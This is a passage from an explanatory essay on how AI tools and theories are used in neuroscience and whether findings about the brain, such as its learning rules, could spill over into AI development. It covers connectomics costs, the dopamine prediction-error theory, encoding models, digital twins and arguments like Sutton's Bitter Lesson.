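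But E11 Bio demonstrated PRISM on about a fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain, and getting the barcodes into nearly every neuron is unsolved. One virus injected into the bloodstream reaches only 5–20% of the brain's cells. It's also unclear how far the savings from PRISM and PATHFINDER can be combined, because PATHFINDER's published results come from electron microscope images, while the barcodes require light microscopy. A separate group offers some reason for optimism, having traced neurons in expanded tissue with software taken directly from electron microscopy and got comparable accuracy after manual proofreading. Payne says that keeping the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, ten times Schons's entire budget, so a cheap project would have to compress the data as they arrived.

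The $100 million figure is therefore a target that depends on several methods working together at a scale nobody has tried. Payne, who forecasts a similar hundredfold reduction, is also promoting his own organisation's technology.

A large fall in proofreading costs is much easier to believe, because other groups are achieving savings by different means. *Autoproof* (2025) reports that an automated system obtained 90% of the value of one proofreading workflow at 80% less cost, and attached 200,000 loose fragments without human help. *ConnectomeBench* (Brown, Kirjner and colleagues, 2025) tests whether general-purpose language models can do some of the work, such as spotting merge errors and repairing split errors. Its successor, *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, 2026), contains 716,485 decisions by expert proofreaders of mouse, human, zebrafish and fly tissue. The group used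 these decisions to train a network that proofreads, so corrections already made by hand reduce the need for new ones. *ConnectomeBench2* still calls proofreading the slowest step in mapping a brain at the level of synapses.

### Recording activity and behaviour

AI has contributed less to the growth in recordings from living brains. Since 2008, the number of neurons researchers record at once has grown from a few hundred to several thousand with electrodes, and from a few thousand to about a million with optical methods. Better probes, microscopes and fluorescent proteins made this possible. Machine learning helped mainly by making the resulting data usable.

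The main computing task in electrode recording is spike sorting, which means working out which neuron produced each spike. An electrode picks up brief voltage spikes from several nearby neurons. Each neuron's spikes have a characteristic shape and reach neighbouring contacts on the probe with different strengths, so software can group the spikes that probably came from the same cell. A person can do this for a few channels, but not for thousands. Much of this software matches spikes against templates and clusters them. This is machine learning in a broad sense, but it draws little on the large networks behind recent AI. Researchers seldom have an independent record of which neuron fired, so the errors are hard to measure.

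Optical recordings need different software, which has to correct for movement and find each cell. Zanichelli and colleagues say that processing a million neurons takes 10 to 20 times as long as recording them, even on a distributed system with at least a terabyte of memory. A two-hour session would take 20 to 40 hours to process.

Deep learning made a bigger difference to the study of behaviour. Researchers used to score videos by eye or attach markers to the animal's body. DeepLabCut, a program released in 2018, starts with a network already trained to recognise objects in photographs. A researcher marks the paws, nose or tail in perhaps 200 frames, and after further training the network finds the same points in the rest of the video. Researchers can then compare a neuron's firing with the position of a paw in every frame. Previously, they might have had only a note that the mouse was grooming.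 The technique came almost entirely from computer vision, including work on tracking people.

### Test images that depend on the neuron

To find out what a neuron in the visual system responds to, researchers traditionally show an animal a set of pictures and see which ones make the neuron fire most. If the set contains faces, trees and houses, the neuron might fire most for a face, but it might have fired more for something nobody thought to include. In a Nature Neuroscience paper, Binxu Wang and Carlos Ponce at Harvard use generative AI to get around this problem. The university summarises the paper in the Harvard Gazette article *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons ‘want’*.

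In these experiments, an image generator turns a list of numbers into a picture, the animal sees the picture, and an electrode measures the neuron's firing rate. A search program changes the numbers, keeps the changes that raise the firing rate, and repeats the cycle until the rate stops rising. Researchers can also run the search on a digital twin, a network trained to predict a brain region's responses, and then test the best images on the animal.

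Wang warns that calling something a "cat neuron" because it responds to a cat can be misleading. The loop reduces the influence of the researcher's intuitions, but the generator has biases too. A generator trained on photographs of objects will tend to produce objects, and the search can't find a picture that the generator is unable to make. A person still has to work out what the highest-scoring images have in common, although the method gives them better evidence than a fixed set of photographs would.

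### Predicting how experiments will turn out

Language models might help at an earlier stage of research, when scientists choose which experiments to run. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) tested this with BrainBench, a set of 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each abstract with a different but coherent result, for example by changing "decreases" to "increases". The task is to pick the real abstract from each pair.

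The team scored a model by its perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to it:

perplexity = exp(−average log p)

Here p is the probability the model assigned to each piece of text, given everything before it. If the model assigned every piece a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice.

The models averaged 81.4%, and 171 human experts averaged 63.4%, on a test where guessing would give 50%. Human accuracy rose to 66.2% when the team counted, for each abstract, only the fifth of respondents who claimed the most expertise on its topic. The models did much worse when they received only the sentences containing the result, so they must have been using the background and methods too. The team found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts.

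The result is impressive, but choosing between two finished abstracts is much easier than predicting an experiment's result from its plan. The real abstracts had also all been published, so a model that had learned which kinds of results journals accept would do well on BrainBench, even if some of those results were wrong.

In a follow-up, *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained small language models from scratch on 20 years of neuroscience papers. For half of the models, they reversed the order of the characters in both the papers and the test. No person learns language that way, yet the backward models did as well as the forward ones. The largest models of both kinds beat the human experts, though at 774 million parameters they are tiny by current standards.

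This makes a high score on BrainBench weak evidence that a model reasons about the brain as a neuroscientist does. It seems more likely that neuroscience papers contain regular patterns linking methods to results, which a flexible enough model can learn in either direction. A laboratory could still use the models' predictions to decide which experiments to run first. In the original study, the models were right more often when they were more confident, and different abstracts were difficult for the models than for the human experts, so a person and a model together might do better than either alone.

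### Faster research without an explanation

A tool can make brain research much faster without showing how brains compute. PATHFINDER reconstructs the shapes of neurons, and spike sorting produces lists of when they fired. Neuroscientists need such data to test an explanation, but somebody still has to come up with the explanation. Similarly, a language model can pick the right abstract without explaining why the experiment came out as it did.

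Researchers published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986 but still can't emulate the worm. Adding recordings of neural activity often isn't enough, because, as Zanichelli and colleagues point out, very different settings of a model can reproduce the same recording. To tell those settings apart, researchers usually have to stimulate or silence particular neurons and see what changes. They would still need those experiments if tracing became more accurate.

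Jeff Lichtman, a leading figure in brain mapping, answered "No" when a writer for Nautilus asked whether we will ever have a holistic understanding of the brain. He and Viren Jain of Google have since argued, in *From Pixels to Minds*, that AI will help create a new definition of understanding the brain, based on function, and will make predictive models of its circuits possible. A researcher could then claim to understand a circuit because her model predicts what it will do, even if she can't state the principle by which it works. That might be enough for a neurologist testing a drug. An AI developer could perhaps copy the model, but would still have to find out which parts were useful for anything other than imitating that circuit.

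## Which models and theories of the brain now come from machine learning?

Neuroscientists have taken some of their explanations of the brain from machine learning, as well as tools. The explanations matter more than the tools for spillovers from neuroscience to AI, because an explanation taken from AI gives developers no new method.

### Dopamine and prediction errors

The best-established case concerns dopamine, a chemical that certain neurons deep in the brain release to many other regions. By the early 1990s, neuroscientists knew that these neurons responded to rewards and that the responses changed as an animal learned, but they couldn't explain why. The explanation came from temporal-difference learning, a method Sutton and Barto had developed for programs that learn from rewards.

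The error that drives this learning follows from the definition of V, the reward still to come. If r(t) is the reward at time t, and γ again discounts later rewards:

V(t) = average of [r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …]

A learner could check its estimate of V(t) by waiting for all the rewards to arrive, but it would have to remember every prediction it had made along the way. There is a shortcut. Everything after the first term is γ times the same sum started one step later, so:

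V(t) = average of [r(t) + γ V(t+1)]

If the learner's estimates are right, the two sides match on average. The temporal-difference error, δ, is the mismatch on a particular occasion:

δ(t) = r(t) + γ V(t+1) − V(t)

Suppose a monkey sees a light, waits a moment and gets a drop of juice worth 1. Let γ be 1 and the learning rate 0.5. After some training, the monkey's estimate is 0.2 when the light comes on and 0.6 during the wait. Before the light it is 0, and it stays there because the light comes at unpredictable times. One trial then produces these errors:

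- The light comes on: 0 + 0.2 − 0 = 0.2
- The wait begins: 0 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4
- The juice arrives: 1 + 0 − 0.6 = 0.4

The monkey adds half of the second error to its estimate for the light, raising it to 0.4, and half of the third error to its estimate for the wait, raising it to 0.8. On the next trial, the error will be 0.4 at the light and only 0.2 at the juice. With more trials, the whole error moves from the juice to the light.

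| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | +1 |
| The one above | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| After training | +1 | 0 |
| After training, without juice | +1 | −1 |

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) matched this pattern to recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys that were learning to touch a lever for juice after a light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired at the light instead and no longer responded to the juice. When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing fell below its usual rate exactly when the juice was due. This dip is the most persuasive part of the evidence because it came more than a second after the light, when there was nothing for the neurons to respond to.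 Something in the brain must therefore have predicted both the juice and its timing.

The neurons also responded the same way to juice and to pieces of apple, and barely responded to unpleasant events such as a puff of air. This fits a signal that represents only how much better or worse than expected things are going. Schultz and colleagues proposed that a dopamine neuron's firing rate is its normal rate plus δ, and that other brain regions use the signal to adjust their synapses and to choose actions.

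One weakness of the model is how it handles time. To predict juice at the right moment, it needs a separate signal for each moment after the light, each with its own adjustable weight, and Schultz and colleagues admitted that virtually nothing was known about how brains do this. They also mention recordings in which the juice came half a second early or late. The neurons fired when the unexpected juice came in both cases, but their firing dipped at the usual time only when the juice was late. A model that kept predicting juice after an early delivery would produce a dip in both cases, so the brain seems to cancel its prediction once the juice has come.

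*Dopamine and temporal difference learning* (Dabney and Kurth-Nelson, 2020) describes the temporal-difference theory of dopamine as one of the most successful quantitative theories in neuroscience, supported by thousands of experiments. The theory gave AI developers more confidence in temporal-difference learning, but it didn't give them a new method.

### Learning more than the average

An ordinary temporal-difference learner predicts only the average reward. If a lever yields nothing or 10 drops of juice equally often, the learner comes to expect 5 drops, an amount it never receives. AI researchers later developed distributional reinforcement learning, which also learns how the possible rewards are spread around the average.

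A simple version keeps many predictions at once. Each one learns from the usual error, but with one learning rate for good surprises (α⁺) and another for bad ones (α⁻). With the lever above, a prediction V stops drifting when the upward and downward corrections balance:

α⁺ × ½ × (10 − V) = α⁻ × ½ × V, so V = 10 × α⁺ / (α⁺ + α⁻)

When the two learning rates are equal, V settles at 5. A predictor that learns three times as fast from good surprises settles at 7.5, and one that learns three times as fast from bad surprises settles at 2.5. Enough predictors with different ratios of the two rates together describe the whole range of rewards. Programs of this type did better than earlier ones on a standard set of 57 Atari games, probably because the extra information helps a network form more useful internal features.

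In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) asked whether dopamine neurons do the same. The team, mostly from DeepMind, analysed recordings that a Harvard laboratory had made in mice. The mice received drops of water in seven sizes, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, and couldn't predict which size would come next. The researchers looked for each neuron's reversal point, the drop size that matched the neuron's prediction and so left its firing rate unchanged.

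If all the neurons reported the same error, their reversal points should have differed only by noise. They differed much more than that. That alone wouldn't prove much, because neurons differ in many ways. But distributional learning also makes the more specific prediction that neurons that respond more strongly to good surprises than to bad ones should have higher reversal points, and the team found this too.

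The researchers also reconstructed the distribution of drop sizes from the firing rates. They had to treat the firing rates as the errors of a distributional learner to do this, so the result is less independent of the theory than the other two. It is still some evidence for the theory, because a wrong theory would probably have given the wrong distribution.

*Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports a similar pattern in single neurons of a primate's anterior cingulate cortex, which helps weigh rewards. The neurons differed consistently in how fast they learned from good and bad surprises, as the theory predicts, though the theory doesn't explain all their differences.

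Dabney and Kurth-Nelson say the discovery validates distributional learning as a direction for AI. That might help a developer choose between research programmes, but AI researchers already had the algorithm, as they did with dopamine in the 1990s. Dabney and Kurth-Nelson also hoped that studying the brain's version further would advance neuroscience in ways that would then benefit AI.

### Transformers and the hippocampus

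The hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex contain neurons that track an animal's location. A place cell fires when the animal is in one spot, while a grid cell fires at many spots spaced regularly across the floor. *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (Whittington, Warren and Behrens, 2021) connects these cells to the transformer.

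They started from an existing neuroscience model called the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine. It moves around a simulated space and has to predict what it will see next. For example, a learner that goes one step north, east, south and west should expect to see whatever was at its starting point, even if it has never taken the last step before. One part of the model keeps track of location by adding up movements, and another stores what the model saw at each location. To recall something, the model compares its current location with every stored memory and adds the memories together, each weighted by how well it matches:

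recalled = sum over memories of (match with current location × memory)

Attention in a transformer uses almost the same formula. The main difference is softmax, a function that turns the match strengths into weights that add up to 1 and favours the best match. If two memories match with strengths 4 and 2, the neuroscience model weights them 2 to 1. Softmax weights them e⁴ to e², or about 7.4 to 1, so the transformer retrieves the better match with much less interference from the other.

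Standard transformers need a label for each word's position in a text, and usually get it from a fixed mathematical pattern. Whittington and colleagues built a transformer that learns how to update its position labels with each movement. After they trained it in many simulated spaces, some of the labels varied across space as the activity of grid cells does. Other units, which calculate how well each memory matches, resembled place cells.

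Whittington and colleagues say they think the two are related because the equations match, not because of these resemblances. They seem right not to rely on the resemblances, since other types of network also develop grid-like units when researchers train them to navigate. But the match is with a model of the hippocampus, so the argument is only as good as that model. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) also limits the comparison to function, excluding anatomy.

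The transformer learned the task from far fewer examples than the neuroscience model, although Whittington and colleagues had not optimised the older model's code and didn't claim the comparison was fair. Engineers had apparently developed a better version of the neuroscientists' mechanism without trying to.

However, Whittington and colleagues also suggested that language models might benefit from learning position labels and inferring them as they go, with grammar taking the place of the structure of space. A theory borrowed from AI can therefore lead to ideas that are new to AI, because researchers have to modify the algorithm to fit the brain, and the modification may be useful in itself.

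### Using networks to predict neurons

Neuroscientists also use trained networks as models of brain regions without claiming to know what algorithm the region runs. The usual method is an encoding model, which predicts neural activity from a stimulus. For vision, researchers build one as follows:

1. They show an animal a set of images and record how strongly each neuron fires.
2. They run the same images through a network that engineers have trained for another purpose, such as naming objects, and record the activity of its units.
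3. Using some of the images, they fit each neuron's firing as a weighted sum of the units: predicted firing = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + b. They usually compress the units into a smaller set of numbers beforehand.
4. They repeat this for each layer of the network and keep the one that fits best.
5. They predict the neuron's responses to the remaining images and correlate the predictions with the recordings.

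The network doesn't change during this process. The neural data determine only the weights in the sum, so a good prediction means the network already contained features closely related to those the neuron responds to.

The correlation needs a correction, because a neuron's response varies even when the animal sees the same image again. Suppose researchers show each image many times, divide the repeats into two halves, and find that a neuron's average responses in the two halves correlate at 0.64. In each half, 64% of the variance is then signal and 36% is noise. A perfect model would predict the signal but not the noise, so its correlation with either half would be √0.64, or 0.8, which is called the noise ceiling. A model with a correlation of 0.6 explains 0.6², or 36%, of the total variance. Since only 64% was predictable, it explains 0.36 ÷ 0.64, or about 56%, of the explainable variance.

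The corrected score depends heavily on the ceiling. If the researchers had put the ceiling at 0.7, the same model would seem to explain 73%.

Encoding models became popular after Yamins and colleagues published *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), a study of the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that monkeys and people use to recognise objects. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) recounts that, surprisingly, a network trained only to classify objects matched these neurons better than one trained to predict the neurons directly. This suggested that the need to recognise objects had shaped this part of the brain, and that engineers who improved computer vision would produce better models of biological vision as a by-product.

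Part of that result may come from the classifier having far more training data, since labelled photographs are much easier to collect than neural recordings. Later work also complicated the interpretation by showing that networks trained without any object labels predict these neurons well too.

### Digital twins and compact models

As neural recordings have grown, training networks directly on them to build digital twins of brain regions has become more attractive. The Transmitter describes a twin that Eric Wang and colleagues trained on recordings from about 135,000 neurons across the visual cortex of mice and published in Nature in April 2025. The mice were watching action films, according to Weiler's *Building AI simulations of the human brain*.

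The twin has a core that all the mice share and smaller parts that the researchers fit to each animal. The core learns what the mice's visual cortices have in common, so fitting the twin to a new mouse requires little additional data, sometimes only four minutes of recordings, according to The Debrief. The Debrief also reports that the twin's predictions were 25–46% more accurate than those of earlier leading models. The twin also predicted responses to types of stimuli it had not been trained on. Researchers could use it to infer a neuron's location and cell type, which they had not trained it to do, so it must have learned something about how the cortex is organised.

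A digital twin's architecture and training method come from machine learning, but what it learns comes from the animal. The encoding models that followed Yamins and colleagues instead took their features from an existing AI system. A twin could contain a computation that no AI developer has thought of, though somebody would have to find it among millions of weights.

Benjamin Cowley and colleagues have tried to make that search easier by shrinking the model. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (2026) describes their study, also in Nature, of V4, an intermediate stage of the visual system. The researchers showed macaques selected natural images, recorded from the visual cortex, and trained large networks until the networks predicted the responses over 30% better than competing models. They then compressed the result to about a thousandth of its size, small enough to attach to an email.

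The compact models are simple enough for people to see how they work. They all break the image into simple features such as edges and colours, then combine these features in different ways to produce each neuron's preferences. Some V4 neurons, for example, respond strongly to dots. Cowley thinks people probably have such neurons too, and the laboratory suggests they might help us notice eyes.

The study is good evidence that researchers can come to understand how a large predictive model works. Linsley and colleagues cite another example, in which researchers trained networks on recordings from the salamander retina, then examined the networks' units to explain how the retina anticipates moving objects. But an explanation can be new to neuroscience without being new to AI. It would not surprise an engineer that V4 neurons combine edges and colours into more complex patterns, because convolutional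 networks do much the same.

### What a high score can hide

A network can predict a neuron's responses well without doing what the neuron does. Bowers and colleagues, in "Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision" (2022), trace the problem to the test images, which are mostly photographs not chosen to distinguish between hypotheses. In photographs, many properties of an object occur together, such as a cat's shape and its fur. If a neuron responds to the shape and a unit in a network responds to the fur, the unit will predict the neuron well on any ordinary set of photographs. The prediction would fail only on unusual images, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin.

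Bowers and colleagues want researchers to test models in controlled experiments that vary one property at a time, as psychologists do with people. They argue that networks with high prediction scores explain few of the results psychologists have obtained this way.

Their criticism applies to how researchers test networks, and doesn't show that networks are the wrong kind of model. For years, as networks got better at recognising objects, their mistakes also became more like people's, which would be an odd coincidence if the networks had nothing in common with human vision. Researchers also have a fairly clear way to improve the tests. If two models predict a neuron equally well on ordinary photographs, researchers can search for images for which the models' predictions differ, and show those images to the animal. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, a computational neuroscientist at Columbia University,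 discusses the approach in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026).

Another problem, raised by Linsley and colleagues, is that better AI has stopped producing better models of the visual cortex. They looked first at Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict neural and behavioural data. Networks became better models of the inferotemporal cortex until they could correctly classify about 70% of the images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. At that point, the best networks explained about half of the neural variance. As accuracy rose further, the fit to the neurons got worse.

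People submit networks to Brain-Score under pseudonyms, often without saying how they built them, so Linsley and colleagues repeated the analysis on hundreds of networks from a standard software library. They used recordings of neurons in monkeys that looked at different parts of natural images. About 30% of the networks (111) recognised objects as accurately as people do, and four did better. One of those four, EVA-02 (2023), matched the recordings about as well as a small network from 2019 did.

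They then split the networks at the point where the trend reversed. Among the less accurate networks, the fit to the neurons improved with accuracy and the amount of training data. Among the more accurate ones, no design feature, such as the number of layers, the amount of training data or whether the network was a transformer, predicted the fit.

A lower score might partly reflect the method. An encoding model can use only weighted sums of a network's units, so it would miss a feature that a newer network represents in a more complicated way. But Linsley and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't involve neurons. In an online game, people marked the parts of a picture they thought were important for recognising the object. The researchers compared these marks with the pixels that most affected each network's answer. A moderately accurate network matched best, capturing about half of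 the variance in people's marks. More accurate networks increasingly relied on other things, such as background textures and watermarks.

The group concluded that recent networks recognise objects by different means from primates. They also showed that this isn't inevitable, because the fit to the inferotemporal cortex improved significantly when they trained networks to rely on the parts of the picture that people had marked. This makes it unlikely that the decline comes only from the scoring method, although the group has an interest in showing that its own training method is needed.

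### Will larger models of the brain explain it?

Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink are among the organisations building foundation models of the brain, large networks that learn from recordings of many individuals and can then be used for many tasks. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in the method behind large language models, hoping that predictions will keep improving as they add data. In November 2026 Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in the Journal of Neuroscience whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain it, and whether an explanation requires modelling the body too.

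Meta's TRIBE v2, released in March 2026, predicts human brain scans from video, sound and language. Its training data included more than 1,000 hours of functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in the blood. Stéphane d'Ascoli and Jean-Rémi King, who helped build the model, told IBM's *The brain in the machine* that it covers many brain areas and tasks, and King hopes it can connect findings that are now scattered across separate experiments. It can sometimes predict the responses of people it has no data on, but its makers say these predictions still need experimental tests.

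There is good scientific reason to expect these models to work. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* explains that neurons in many brain regions share patterns of activity, and that these patterns are similar in different animals doing the same thing. A network trained on some animals can therefore recognise the patterns in others. The models also contain biological knowledge that people can extract. In mice, researchers could tell from the activity alone which visual area a neuron came from, and could distinguish as many as 11 types of excitatory cell.

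It is much less certain that people can extract a theory. The same article notes that Newton's laws are short enough to explain to a child on a spinning chair, and asks whether anyone will find such a short description of a network with a vast number of parameters. It warns that a network without one could be like the map in a Jorge Luis Borges story, which is as large as the empire it depicts and useless. Cowley's compact models are encouraging, but they cover one visual area, and nobody knows whether a model of decision-making across the whole brain would compress as well.

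The article also gives a reason for including the body. The signal that reaches the cortex from the eye depends on where the animal is looking, how alert it is and what it has just done. A large enough network could in theory learn all these effects from recordings, but it might need an impractical amount of data. A model with a simulated body and surroundings could separate the effects more easily.

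Other researchers take a middle position. In The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience, Brown researchers say* (2026), Ellie Pavlick and a colleague expect the training methods behind language models to transform neuroscience if scientists learn more about how the resulting models work internally. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (2026), Toneva recommends using AI models as biologists use fruit flies, by altering them and observing what happens. Researchers can remove any component of a network and repeat the experiment a thousand times, which they can't do with a person.

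### What fit and misfit mean for spillovers

When an existing AI system predicts a brain region's activity well, AI may already have the brain's solution, in which case explaining that region further would give developers little. Dopamine is the best example, because the match extends to the individual terms of an equation. The case is weaker for vision, where accurate prediction may only mean that the network and the brain use different features that happen to occur together in photographs.

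The growing misfit that Linsley and colleagues found has the opposite implication. If better networks are worse models of the visual cortex, the cortex may have a solution that AI lacks. But that solution needn't be better for every task. Some of the networks that fit the brain worst recognise ImageNet objects better than people do, so a developer who cares only about that task has no reason to copy the monkey's visual cortex.

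She might have a reason to use the primate method if it is better at something else. The networks that Linsley and colleagues trained to look where people look also became more human-like in their sensitivity to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image that make a network misidentify it. They want vision scientists to stop following AI and look for the principles behind primate vision, which could guide the design of networks that see as people do from the outset. If that programme succeeds, it will produce methods that AI doesn't already have, so spillovers are more likely to come from the parts of the brain that current AI models explain badly than from those they explain well.

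## What is the case that the spillover worry is outdated, and where is it weak?

People who think the spillover worry is outdated give four main reasons: neuroscience has contributed less and less to AI, scaling up general methods works better than copying brains, the brain's methods suit cells rather than computer chips, and AI is improving so fast that brain research will arrive too late to matter. Depending on the reason, the conclusion might be that a spillover is impossible, unlikely, or likely but too small to worry about. Someone could accept all four reasons and still think a spillover is possible.

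### A shrinking debt

Someone who expects little from neuroscience can argue that AI has come to rely on it less over time. Fukushima based the neocognitron on recordings from the visual cortex, Sutton and Barto developed temporal-difference learning with very little help from biology, and the transformer doesn't depend on any known finding about the brain.

The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* describes how much less brain-like language models have become. A decade ago, the most promising approach to speech and language seemed to be recurrent networks, in which the units' activity at one moment feeds into their activity at the next, as it does in the brain. Transformers, which replaced them after 2017, have no such loops. They also calculate attention by multiplying one set of activities by another. A synapse multiplies a neuron's activity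 by the strength of a connection, so it is hard to see how neurons would multiply activities together.

The years since 2022 have been a fair test of the opposite view, that AI progress depends on neuroscience. That year a group of prominent scientists, including the deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, called for much more research on brains and AI together. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience* endorsed their paper and went further. It argued that aeronautical engineers could depart from the design of birds only because they had a theory of flight that covered both birds and planes, and that AI researchers had no such theory of intelligence. Trying to reach human-level AI by adding data and computing power was therefore "a fool's errand". AI has since improved enormously with little visible help from neuroscience. Human-level AI may still need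 such a theory, but anyone who relied on this argument in 2022 would have expected much slower progress.

Extrapolating the trend, however, assumes that neuroscientists will keep producing the same kind of evidence. Most of the evidence AI researchers could have used so far came from recordings of a few cells at a time, or from brain scans in which one measurement typically averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. No brain scan could reveal the brain's learning rule. To find it, researchers would have to follow many individual synapses and neurons while an animal learns. Even if AI keeps growing out of current systems, such measurements might yield a different kind of insight, more directly useful to developers.

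Better data may not be enough. In *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, Gershman argues that researchers can find principles in data only if they know what kind of structure they are looking for, and that this knowledge has usually come from other fields. If he is right, a complete map of the cortex would help only researchers who already had roughly the right theory.

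The Transmitter's essay gives ChatGPT as a modern example. OpenAI knows its every connection and weight, but this hasn't led to any immediate or deep understanding of how it works. This is weaker evidence against spillovers than it seems, because engineers do understand how ChatGPT learned. Backpropagation fits on about a page, while the network it produced has a vast number of weights that are very hard to interpret. If brains are similar, their learning rule could be much easier to understand than the contents of any particular brain. But developers wouldn't get the rule from a wiring diagram alone, since that shows the connections at a single moment and not how they change.

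Some people in the AI industry still expect neuroscience to produce discoveries useful to AI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Poggio Lab, a research group at MIT, that there are things we don't understand about brains that "would be very helpful to our models". He can't know this until somebody discovers them, but his remark suggests that at least one large AI company has people who would notice such a discovery.

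The track record makes a large spillover unlikely in any given year, but it can't rule one out. It is also poor evidence about what researchers will learn from kinds of data they are only starting to collect.

### Computing power against borrowed designs

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that borrowed designs keep losing to general methods because computing power keeps getting cheaper. A researcher with a fixed amount of computing power can improve a program only by building in more knowledge of the problem, which usually helps at first. Within a few years, though, much more computing power becomes available, and general methods that can use it overtake the specialised program. Sutton thinks the two methods that can use almost any amount of computing power are search and learning.

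He takes his examples from the history of AI. Many computer chess researchers spent years building human understanding of the game into their programs, and were dismayed when a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion in 1997. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, programs with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. Findings about the brain look like one more kind of knowledge to build in, so by this reasoning programs that rely on them should lose too.

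But most of Sutton's examples concern people who built in what they believed about their own thinking. Chess programmers, for example, didn't know what the neurons in a grandmaster's brain were doing. Sutton also notes that researchers have dropped nearly everything they once built into vision networks, except convolution and certain kinds of invariance. Convolution is the only idea on his list that clearly draws on physiology. Networks without it have since done as well when trained on enough data, which fits his argument better than convolution's survival did.

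He also thinks the contents of minds are too complex to build into AI, and that people should instead build in "meta-methods" that can discover those contents. A learning rule taken from the brain would be a meta-method, so his argument gives no reason to expect it to fail.

The size of the human genome gives some reason to think that the brain's own meta-methods are compact. The genome holds less than a gigabyte of information and has to specify the whole body, while a brain has about a hundred trillion synapses. The genome is too small to specify the strength of each synapse, so most of the detail has to come from development and learning. But a compact rule could still be hard to find, and neuroscientists have been looking for decades.

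Developers also need a method to scale, and their choice matters a great deal. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared methods by how much computation each needs to reach the same performance. A new method that needs a tenth as much as the old one has a gain of 10. The researchers ran ablations on a small transformer, removing or replacing one component at a time, and most changes had a gain of less than 2.

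Replacing an older recurrent network, the LSTM, with a transformer made a much bigger difference, and one that grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the gap was about 77 times at the scale of leading models in 2017. They also estimated that the transformer and a better way of dividing computation between model size and the amount of training data together account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale.

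These are long extrapolations, since none of the models in the scaling experiments had more than 29 million adjustable weights. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which analysed published results from 230 models, estimates a much smaller gain from the transformer, about sevenfold. Even that is about 20% of nine years' progress in algorithms, or nearly two years' worth from a single design.

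Neither of the two big changes came from neuroscience, which adds to its poor track record. But both changes also show that good ideas matter as well as computing power. If neuroscientists found a learning rule whose advantage grew with scale, as the transformer's apparently did, the companies with the largest data centres would gain the most and could start using it almost at once.

Some AI researchers think new ideas are becoming more important again. The Decoder (2025) reported that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks adding computing power and data no longer guarantees progress. He points out that people learn far more efficiently than current models, possibly because emotions signal how well they are doing, much as the estimate V does in temporal-difference learning. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he dates the age of scaling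 to roughly 2020–2025 and expects another age of research from 2026.

Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded a company that has raised $3 billion to pursue new ideas, so he has an interest in this being true. AI also kept improving quickly in 2026, which suggests that the industry's existing mix of scaling and research still works. But if he is even partly right, developers have more reason than they did in 2022 to look at how brains learn.

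Sutton's argument is therefore good evidence that copying particular details of the brain will rarely be worthwhile, which makes spillovers of that kind unlikely. But it gives no reason to expect a spillover to be small if neuroscience provides AI with a better general method of learning.

### Brains and graphics processors

Laydevant, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *The hardware is the software*, imagine intelligent aliens that evolved to think with laser light. Light carries information over long distances very efficiently, whereas communication in the human cortex uses about 35 times as much energy as computation. Their brains would therefore have a very different structure from ours, though the aliens would still need to predict their surroundings to move about. Much of what neuroscientists find in our brains may therefore be a solution to the problems of building a computer out of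 cells.

AI runs on graphics processors, which are very good at multiplying large tables of numbers, and Lavdevant and colleagues think this has shaped modern AI more than neuroscience has. A brain can save energy when only 2% of its neurons are active, because the others mostly stay quiet. But if 2% of the units are active in an AI layer of 10,000, and each unit connects to all 10,000 units in the next layer, a graphics processor that multiplies the full table still does all 100 million multiplications, including 98 million by zero. Software can skip the zeros, but if they are scattered irregularly, the processor often runs so much less efficiently that little time is saved.

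Learning rules may have the same problem. Neurons have no obvious way to send the detailed error signals that backpropagation needs, so synapses probably change based on local information alone. Computers can send these signals easily, so if neuroscientists discovered how the brain learns without backpropagation, they might only have solved a problem that computers don't have.

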